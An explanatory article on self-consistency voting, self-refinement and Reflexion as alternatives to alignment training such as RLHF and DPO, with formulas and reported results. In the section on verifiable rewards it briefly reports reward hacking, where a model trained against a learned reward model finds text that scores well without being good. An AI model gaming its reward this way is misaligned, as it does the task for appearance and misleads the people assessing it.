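# Self-consistency and self-refinement as alternatives to further alignment training

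## Two ways to improve a model's answers: more computation or more training

Self-consistency and self-refinement are two methods for getting better answers from a large language model without changing the model. In self-consistency, a program asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common final answer. In self-refinement, the model writes an answer, criticises it, and then revises it. Both methods use extra computation on every question. The usual alternative is to use the computation beforehand, on further training that changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that a single attempt produces a better answer. Much of this training is called alignment because it aims to make the model behave as people want.

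Researchers call the first approach test-time scaling, or inference-time scaling. The survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) defines it as using extra computation while the model is answering, without changing its weights. Training is a large one-time expense, after which the cost of each answer is fairly predictable. Test-time scaling needs little or no preparation, but the user pays for the extra computation on every question, and pays more the longer the model works.

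### Sampling, temperature and chains of thought

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever text it has already written. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the computer draws the next token at random according to them. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the formula with an adjustable number $T$, the temperature:

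$$\Pr(\text{token } i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token's probability rises to 87% at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 51% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token and so in principle gives the same text each time for the same question. Developers often also restrict the draw to the $k$ most probable tokens, or to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes some threshold. This excludes the many improbable tokens that would turn the text into nonsense.

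The best temperature depends on how the samples will be used. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured this on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. For a small version of Codex, a temperature of 0.2 worked best when a single sample had to be right. When at least one of 100 samples had to be right, 0.8 worked best, because samples differ more at higher temperatures.

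A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, John is twice as old as Mary, Mary will be 10 in three years, and the model must work out John's age. A model that answers immediately may say 20 because it associates "twice" with "10". A model that first writes that Mary is now 7 only has to double that to get 14. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" is sometimes enough to make a model reason this way.

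The chain is also why one question can get several different answers. The model samples each token at random, then computes the next one from the text that includes it. One sample might begin with Mary's present age. Another might begin by doubling 10, and could then end at 20, at 17 if the model subtracts the three years too late, or back at 14 if it corrects the mistake. Voting relies on this variety, since at temperature zero every sample would be the same.

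### Training on preferences

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. This teaches it to continue text, but not necessarily to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described a three-step method for addressing this problem, which became standard, and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

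The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The last step was reinforcement learning. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

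The method became well known because of its results. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size in about 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues added two cautions that still hold. The training aligned the model mostly with the preferences of the contractors and researchers, rather than with any broader "human values". It also lowered performance on some public language benchmarks, a loss they called an "alignment tax" and could largely undo by mixing ordinary pretraining into the last step.

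Turning rankings into scores for a reward model requires an assumption about how people choose. The common one, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by 1 point, and 95% if it leads by 3. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices.

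Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the aim of the reinforcement learning step as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The first term is the expected reward, that is, the average score of the answers the model now gives. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become; it is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets the price of a given amount of change.

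Without the penalty, training would push the model towards whatever text the reward model scores highest, including odd text for which the scores are meaningless. The penalty keeps the model near text that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Preventing this collapse also matters for voting, because a model that has lost its variety gives almost the same answer in every sample.

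The objective has an exact solution, and it shows what this kind of training does to a model's answers:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal trained model reweights the starting model's probabilities by reward. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher, that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. An answer that the starting model could never give still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

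Rafailov and colleagues turned this solution into a shortcut. If the reward determines the ideal model, then the ideal model also determines the reward, up to a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. One can therefore skip the reward model and train directly on pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

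where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that converts a difference in scores into a probability. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the starting model, lowers that of the rejected one, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion weights it did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a short dialogue. Those are small models by later standards, but convenience was a large part of the appeal anyway. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out, the PPO version has to hold four networks in memory at once.

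In training on AI feedback, a language model rather than a person compares the answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, the model works from written principles. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used AI feedback to build a reward model for helpfulness. Its researchers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled. They then averaged the verdicts and discarded pairs without a clear winner, which left 66,000 pairs.

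### Training on answers that a program can check

When a mathematics problem has a known result, or a program has a set of tests, a few lines of code can check the answer and supply the reward, without any preference judgments. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, starting from a pretrained model and skipping supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct result and for the required format, and training made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. The researchers did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen that long reinforcement learning with such models leads to reward hacking, in which a model finds text that scores well without being good. For the same reason, when they later used preference rewards to improve the general helpfulness and harmlessness of the finished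 DeepSeek-R1, they did so only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems that DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Voting over several samples then raised the share solved to 86.7%. In this example from early 2025, voting still improved accuracy after heavy training.

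The model's chains of thought also grew much longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and began to include checks of earlier steps, changes of approach and a sudden increase in the word "wait". A reasoning model is one that has learned through reinforcement learning to write such long chains, often with checks of its own work. It combines the two approaches, because training changed its weights and one effect of that change is that the model uses more computation on each answer.

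### Three ways to keep score

Once a model gives several answers to a question, "how often is it right?" has more than one meaning. Accuracy of one sample is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Accuracy of the vote, sometimes written Cons@k, is the chance that the most common of $k$ answers is correct. Imagine two yes-or-no questions, one of which the model gets right in 60% of samples and the other in 40%, with five samples for each:

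| | One sample | Pass@5 | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 60% | 99% | 68% |
| Second question | 40% | 92% | 32% |
| Average | 50% | 96% | 50% |

The pass@5 score is high, but random guessing would reach 97% on yes-or-no questions because only one of the five answers has to be correct. Majority voting raises accuracy on the first question and lowers it by the same amount on the second, where the model is more likely to give the wrong answer.

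In practice nobody knows the true percentages, so researchers estimate them. Chen and colleagues drew $n = 200$ samples for each programming problem, counted the number $c$ that passed the tests, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. With 50 correct samples out of 200, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 95%. The estimate requires every sample to be an independent draw for the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds violated where evaluators count the test cases of a single program as if they were separate attempts.

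A user can achieve a model's pass@k score only with a perfect way of picking a correct answer from k samples. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100 samples when the tests were used to choose among them. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%, about a sixth of the gain achieved with the tests. The samples usually included a correct program, but it was hard to identify. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) still lists selection as one of the two bottlenecks of this approach, along with the delay of generating many full solutions.

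The general form of such picking is best-of-N: sample $N$ answers, have a reward model or some other judge score each, and return the top one. It works only as well as its judge. A reward model can thus serve either approach, choosing among finished answers today or steering the weights in training. The same is true of the other judges:

| What judges the answer | Improvement kept in this one answer | Improvement kept in the weights |
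|---|---|---|
| A count of final answers | Self-consistency | Fine-tuning on the answers that win the vote |
| The model itself | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning on revised answers, or on the model's own preferences |
| People's preferences, or a reward model fitted to them | Best-of-N | RLHF, DPO |
| An outside test | Sampling until a program passes | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |

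There are roughly three ways to get better answers from an existing model. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and picks the most common final answer, on the assumption that an answer reached by separate chains is probably right. Self-refinement has the model criticize and revise its own draft. It can be used even for essays and letters, where samples rarely match and so can't be put to a vote. Further training is done once and is meant to make each later answer better in a single pass.

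## The case for voting over many sampled answers

Voting can help because a model can often solve a problem that it gets wrong on a particular attempt. A chain of thought can go wrong in many ways, so failed attempts tend to scatter over different wrong answers, while successful attempts all reach the same one. The right answer may therefore be more common than any single wrong answer even when most attempts fail, and a program can find it by counting answers. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) still gives this as the premise of self-consistency.

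Majority voting needs no judge, labelled data or training. It works on any model that a user can sample from, including one available only through a paid interface.

### The original procedure and its results

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method at Google. They first gave the model a few worked examples, each with its reasoning written out, followed by the new question. They then sampled $m$ outputs at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. A short program extracted the final answer $a_i$ from each output, usually whatever followed the words "The answer is", and returned

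$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if output $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for $a$. Only the final answers are counted, so two chains that reach 25 by different reasoning both add a vote for 25.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" gives the example of a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain of reasoning subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached the correct answer, 25.

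The researchers tested four models of 20 billion to 540 billion weights, without training any of them further. They drew 40 samples per question, repeated the experiment 10 times, and compared the average with a single greedy chain. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | One greedy chain | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion weights | 4.1% | 7.3% |
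| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The best earlier result on GSM8K was 55%, from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on thousands of examples and paired with a second network that checked its solutions. With voting, PaLM beat this by 19 points without any training on the task. Most of that lead came from the vote, since PaLM's single greedy chain was only 1.5 points ahead.

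Gains were smaller on commonsense questions, about 1 to 6 points for PaLM. Voting also did not help a model that could not do the task at all. UL2 scored 0% at joining the last letters of four words, with either one chain or 40.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the output's probability under the model, but this did not improve accuracy. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 74.1% when votes were weighted by length-adjusted probability and 74.4% when all votes counted equally. The adjusted probabilities of right and wrong solutions were so similar that the weights hardly differed. Without the length adjustment, the score fell to 59.9%, because each extra token lowers an output's probability and a few short outputs dominated the vote.

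These models date from 2022, but voting also helped the reasoning models of 2025. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu et al., 2025) tested GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 91.8% of the problems with one chain and 97.0% with a vote over 512 chains. On HMMT, another competition, voting raised its score from 78.9% to 92.9%. Few users would pay for 512 chains per question, but Wang and colleagues had already advised starting with 5 or 10, which gave most of the gain in their experiments.

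### Why counting works

The simplest case is a question with two possible answers. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance that an odd number $k$ of votes gives the right majority is

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

Each term is the chance of exactly $j$ correct votes, and the sum covers every $j$ that makes a majority. For $p = 0.6$, going from five votes to fifteen raises the chance of a correct majority from 68% to 79%. This is the arithmetic of Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves the theorem's main claim, that $P_k$ approaches 1 as votes are added whenever $p$ is above one half. By symmetry, $P_k$ approaches 0 whenever $p$ is below one half.

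A question with many possible answers is more forgiving. Suppose that the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Two samples with the right answer out of five are often enough to win, because the other three often disagree with one another. With ties broken at random, the figures are:

| Chance of each answer in one sample | One sample | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 |
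|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60%, wrong 40% | 60% | 68% | 79% |
| Right 40%, wrong 60% | 40% | 32% | 21% |
| Right 40%, six wrong answers at 10% each | 40% | 60% | 86% |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy per sample, yet voting halves accuracy in one and doubles it in the other. The effect of voting therefore depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as how many there are. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that a log recording only whether each sample was correct is not, in general, enough to calculate the accuracy of the vote.

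A short proof covers any number of possible answers. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the probability of the model's most common answer and that of the runner-up. Take any rival answer and follow the favourite's lead over it as the votes come in. Each vote changes the lead by $+1$, $0$ or $-1$, and the average change is at least $\gamma$. A standard result on sums of independent numbers, Hoeffding's inequality, then says that after $K$ votes the chance of the lead being zero or less is at most $e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$. Adding up this chance over all the rivals gives the bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026): if there are $A$ possible answers,

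$$\Pr(\text{the vote returns the favourite}) \;\geq\; 1 - (A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

In the example with seven answers, $\gamma$ is 0.3, and the bound guarantees at least 93% accuracy with 100 votes. The bound is conservative, since 15 votes already give 86%.

The proof shows only that the vote converges to the modal answer, the one to which the model gives the highest probability, so the vote is right in the limit only if that answer is right. The usual objection to applying Condorcet's theorem to real juries is that jurors influence one another or share the same misleading evidence. Samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, since the computer draws each of them separately, but a misconception in the model can affect most of the chains. A wrong answer then becomes the modal one, and more votes make it more likely to win. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics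 in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found both situations in a single task, where GPT-OSS-120B made yes-or-no judgments about coding work. The model was right more often than not on about 80% of the items, and on the rest, more votes made the majority more likely to be wrong.

The modal answer can also differ from the answer at the end of the most probable chain. Suppose the most probable chain has a probability of 20% and ends at 40, while five other chains have a probability of 10% each and all end at 25. A search for the most probable text would return 40, but voting would favour 25, whose total probability is 50%. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting converges to the answer with the highest probability after summing over all the reasoning paths that lead to it. Greedy decoding follows only one path, so voting can improve on it even though both rely on the same model's probabilities.

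The number of samples that voting needs depends on the gap $\gamma$ between the shares of the two most common answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva model for mathematics, estimates that identifying the most common answer with 95% confidence takes up to about $4/\gamma^2$ samples, or 100 for a gap of 20 percentage points and 10,000 for a gap of 2. On most questions, the gap is either wide enough for a few samples to identify the most common answer or too narrow for any practical number to do so. Accuracy under voting therefore soon levels off, while pass@k keeps rising as rare correct answers turn up among the samples.

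The size of the majority also gives some indication of whether the answer is correct. In the original experiments, the model was right more often when more of its samples agreed, and Wang and colleagues proposed agreement as a measure of confidence. Later evidence is less encouraging. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve of its tests, but never one above 0.6.

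### Text without a single final answer

Computer programs, like essays, rarely match word for word, but one can run all the sampled programs on the same inputs and count those with the same outputs as the same answer, even if their code differs.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) extends voting to ordinary prose. The researchers put several sampled responses, usually eight, into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. With Google's PaLM 2-L, this scored 90.2% on GSM8K, close to the 90.4% from counting answers. They also tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of free-text questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. A separate model trained on human judgments rated 67.7% of the selected answers as truthful, compared with 62.1% of greedy answers.

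The model only has to pick the response that agrees best with the others, which Chen and colleagues argue is easier than deciding which one is correct. But accuracy on GSM8K fell when they raised the number of responses from 8 to 16, perhaps because the prompt had become too long for the model to keep track of them. Oh and Lee also report that universal self-consistency loses accuracy on questions with short answers. Their alternative, Latent Self-Consistency, compares learned numerical summaries of the responses and adds at most 0.9% to the running time.

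One can also leave the model out of the selection and choose the response most similar to the rest. Given $n$ responses and a function $G$ that measures how similar two texts are, the rule is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y'} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(y_i, y')$$

Each response's score is its average similarity to the whole set, and the response with the highest score is chosen. Researchers in machine translation have long used this rule under the name minimum Bayes risk decoding. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that self-consistency is a special case of it. If the similarity measure $G$ is 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they do not, a response's score is its share of the vote. With a measure that gives partial credit, two summaries that have most of their facts in common raise each other's scores even if they share no sentence.

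The choice of measure matters because the selected text inherits the measure's biases. Selecting by BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, leads to shorter sentences. COMET, a neural network that scores translations, is not very sensitive to errors in names and numbers, so selecting by it produces more of them.

### What a vote can mean for preferences

On matters of preference, there is less reason to think the most common response is the best one. Separate chains agree in arithmetic because there is a correct result to find, but sampled letters of condolence may agree because the model tends to use certain phrases. Choosing the most typical letter guards against an odd or careless sample, but it also rules out an unusually good letter, which will be unlike the others.

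Some evidence suggests that the most consistent free-text answer is not always the best one. When Chen and colleagues asked PaLM 2-L to choose the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, its score for word overlap with an expert's summary rose from 40.2 to 42.4. Greedy decoding had scored 38.8, so switching from consistency to detail improved the score more than choosing for consistency had. Word overlap is only a rough measure of what readers like, but Bertsch and colleagues cite more direct evidence from translation, where people do not prefer the version of the method that maximises the similarity measure.

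A vote is possible when the answer is a choice between fixed options, such as which of two replies is more polite, but all the votes come from one model. Suppose it favours reply A in 60% of samples and reply B in 40%, perhaps because people divide that way. Single samples would reproduce that split. A vote over 41 samples would return A about 90% of the time, and a much larger vote would hardly ever return B. Voting measures the model's own leaning more reliably, but it adds no information about what people want. If the leaning is wrong, that information has to come from outside, for example through a prompt, a reward model or preference training.

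### Giving some votes more weight

A plain vote treats a confused chain and a clean one alike. Confidence-weighted voting multiplies each vote by a score $c_i$ for the chain behind it:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) illustrates how much weighted voting could reduce the number of samples needed. With two possible answers and 60% accuracy per sample, a plain vote needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If correct answers counted double, fewer than 10 would be enough.

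Votes can also be weighted by the model's own confidence in each answer. After each reasoning chain, the model rates its answer as 0 or 1, and the probability it gives to "1" becomes the vote's weight, after rescaling for each question. This adds about 20 tokens per chain. Across nine open models and four sets of questions, ten weighted votes were as accurate as 18.6 plain ones on average. With the same number of votes, weighting improved accuracy by only about 1%, so its main benefit is needing fewer samples.

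A useful confidence score has to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which the usual tests of confidence don't measure. A model might be right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and assign a confidence of 0.95 to every easy answer and 0.05 to every hard one. Its confidence would match its accuracy perfectly, yet all the votes on any one question would have equal weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. Their best score ranked the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Though modest, this improvement over guessing was enough to reduce the number of samples needed by almost half.

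Other scores use the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. Fu and colleagues averaged a measure of confidence over all the tokens of each chain. Weighting votes by this average changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in any of their tests. Discarding chains had larger effects. When they kept only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT, because it sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested similar scores with 128 chains per question instead of 512, and they barely changed the result of a plain vote unless the filter discarded most of the chains.

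The length of the chain is an even simpler signal. Several studies have found that longer chains are more often wrong, possibly because errors accumulate or because a model that is stuck keeps writing. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, turn this into a weight:

$$c(\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 \ell)}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the chain's length, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The method starts with $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = -1$, so a chain one standard deviation shorter than average has a weight of 0.73 and a chain one standard deviation longer has a weight of 0.27. With these weights, two short chains that end at 15 would outvote three long chains that end at 12, by 1.46 to 0.81.

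The program then adjusts the curve for each question. It takes an unweighted vote, labels the chains that agree with the winning answer as correct and the others as incorrect, and changes $w_0$ and $w_1$ to fit these labels better. It recounts the votes with the new weights and carries the curve over to the next question. The language model does not change, and the extra computation takes less than a thousandth of a second per question.

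Parascandolo and colleagues tested open models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Average accuracy rose from 57.1% with a plain vote to 58.9% in one set of tests with 16 samples per question, and from 71.8% to 73.7% in another with four. The largest gain, from 56.7% to 62.4%, came from small models that were not trained for long reasoning, with ten samples. But for the comparisons with ten and 16 samples, they took the plain vote's scores from earlier papers rather than recounting the same samples, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gain. Results on individual tests also varied. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus fell from 93.3% to 79.4% on one half of AIME 2025, though that half has only 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 points.

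The method also takes its labels from the plain vote. When the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, the method labels chains that reach that answer as correct and chains that reach the right answer as incorrect. The curve can still be useful if such questions are a minority, because it is fitted to all the questions together. But if the model is usually wrong on some kind of question, the curve would favour the chains that lead to the error.

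## The case for having the model criticise and rewrite its answer

Voting can only return an answer that is already among the samples. If every sampled draft of an email is too blunt, the most typical draft will be too blunt as well. Self-refinement has the model revise its draft, so the result can be better than anything it wrote at first.

The first argument for the method is that judging a draft can be easier than writing a good one. A model that has to fit 25 given words into one sentence may forget several of them, but it can then find the missing words by comparing the sentence with the list. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), who introduced the best-known version of the method in *SELF-REFINE*, argue that a model can often give useful feedback on an answer that it failed to get right the first time.

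A critique also gives more information than a vote or a score. A reward model's score might be enough to rank one report below another, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the weaker one. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, point out that a written critique can identify the weak aspect, explain why it falls short and propose a change. The standard for the critique is also part of a prompt, so anyone can change it by editing a few words, whereas changing a reward model's standard means collecting new comparisons and training again.

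### How the loop works

Self-Refine, the method of Madaan and colleagues, uses one model $M$ and three prompts, each with a few worked examples. Given a request $x$, the model first writes a draft:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

The sign $\|$ means that the program joins the texts together. The program then gives the draft back to the same model with a second prompt, which asks for feedback:

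$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

The examples in this prompt show feedback that is specific, meaning that it picks out the phrase or line at fault, and actionable, meaning that it proposes a change. If a program adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop, good feedback would identify the loop as the slow part and suggest the formula $n(n+1)/2$. A third prompt asks for the revision:

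$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

This prompt includes every earlier draft and critique so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, usually no more than four in the 2023 experiments, or when the feedback contains a stopping signal, such as a high enough score.

The program normally returns the last version, but a revision can improve one quality and damage another. In one run, the model wrote four acronyms for a title, one after another, and scored them 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. For tasks like this, the program returns the version with the highest score.

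Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The model has the company's policy of posting replacement parts within two working days. The feedback prompt requires the reply to tell the customer what the company will do and by when, and not to suggest that she is at fault. The first draft reads: "We are sorry for any inconvenience. Customers should inspect items on delivery. Please contact us if you need further help."

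Under the first criterion, the model writes that the draft offers no remedy or date, and suggests promising a new lid within two working days. Under the second, it quotes the sentence about inspecting items and suggests deleting it. The revision reads: "We are sorry that your kettle arrived with a cracked lid. We will post a new lid within two working days, and you do not need to return the old one." This version meets both criteria, so the loop stops.

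The revised reply is clearly better, but its last clause is a promise that isn't in the policy. Neither criterion covers invented promises, so the model wasn't told to look for them. Someone who noticed the problem could add a third criterion with one more line in the prompt.

### Results on seven tasks

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table gives each model's score with and without refinement.

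| Task | Score | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym for a title | Preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Variables with suitable names | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
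| Writing a sentence with 20–30 given words | Coverage of the words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The average gain over all 21 comparisons is 18.7 points, which the paper rounds to about 20. Most of the gain comes from the first five tasks, where the average is 25 points. Code optimisation gained 7 points on average and mathematics gained 0.1. By the paper's confidence intervals, the improvement was statistically significant on six of the seven tasks for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and three for GPT-3.5.

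The preference scores also make the gains look larger than they would on an ordinary accuracy scale. A language model, usually GPT-4, compared the original version with the refined one, and each version's score is the share of comparisons it won. In dialogue the two scores add up to 100, so GPT-4's gain of 49 points means that the judge preferred the refined reply about three times out of four. Two equally good sets of replies would have scored 50 each.

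The researchers also judged the outputs themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. For GPT-4's dialogue replies, they preferred the refined version in 54% of cases and the original in 16%, and rated the rest equal. For GPT-3.5, they preferred the refined version in 36% of cases and the original in 23%, a much smaller margin than the automatic judge gave. The initial dialogue prompt already listed the ten qualities that the judges looked for, such as being specific and engaging, so the gain did not come merely from telling the model what they wanted.

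In the sentiment task, refinement mostly made the reviews more vivid. According to a standard sentiment classifier, GPT-3.5 already produced a positive review every time it was supposed to, and a negative one 92% of the time. Refinement raised the second figure only to 93.6%. The preference judge also scored colourful language higher, rating "utterly terrible" above "disappointing".

The results on constrained sentences better fit the argument about judging and writing, because a missing word is easy to find and the fix is obvious. The average score across the three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round and to 49.7 after three rounds.

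Errors in mathematics are harder to see. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, so the model usually had nothing to revise. When the program used the answer key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong, GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, ChatGPT from 74.8% to 76.2% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.8%. This set-up also prevents the model from spoiling correct answers. A user who had the answer key would not need the model, but the experiment suggests that detecting the error was part of the difficulty. Later research found that refinement without outside information can lower accuracy.

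Madaan and colleagues then varied the feedback. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it rewrote the review without any. On code optimisation the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, compared with 23.9 for the first draft, but even the gain from the first draft to specific feedback was within the margin of error. They also read 35 failed attempts at refinement in mathematics and code optimisation. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of these and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model received good feedback and carried it out badly in only 6%, so these models found it harder to write an accurate critique than to act on one.

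### Reflexion: trying again after a failure

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) have the model criticise its work after a signal that an attempt has failed. They designed the method for agents, systems in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as searching a website or running code. The model attempts the whole task, and an evaluator, which can be a test, a fixed rule or another call to a model, decides whether it succeeded. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently. The program adds the note to a memory, which usually holds the last one to three notes, and the model starts the task again with the memory in its prompt.

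In Self-Refine, the model edits an existing draft and keeps no history after the loop ends. In Reflexion, an agent usually starts over, but it carries the written lesson into the next attempt. For programming tasks, it also sees its previous code and the test results.

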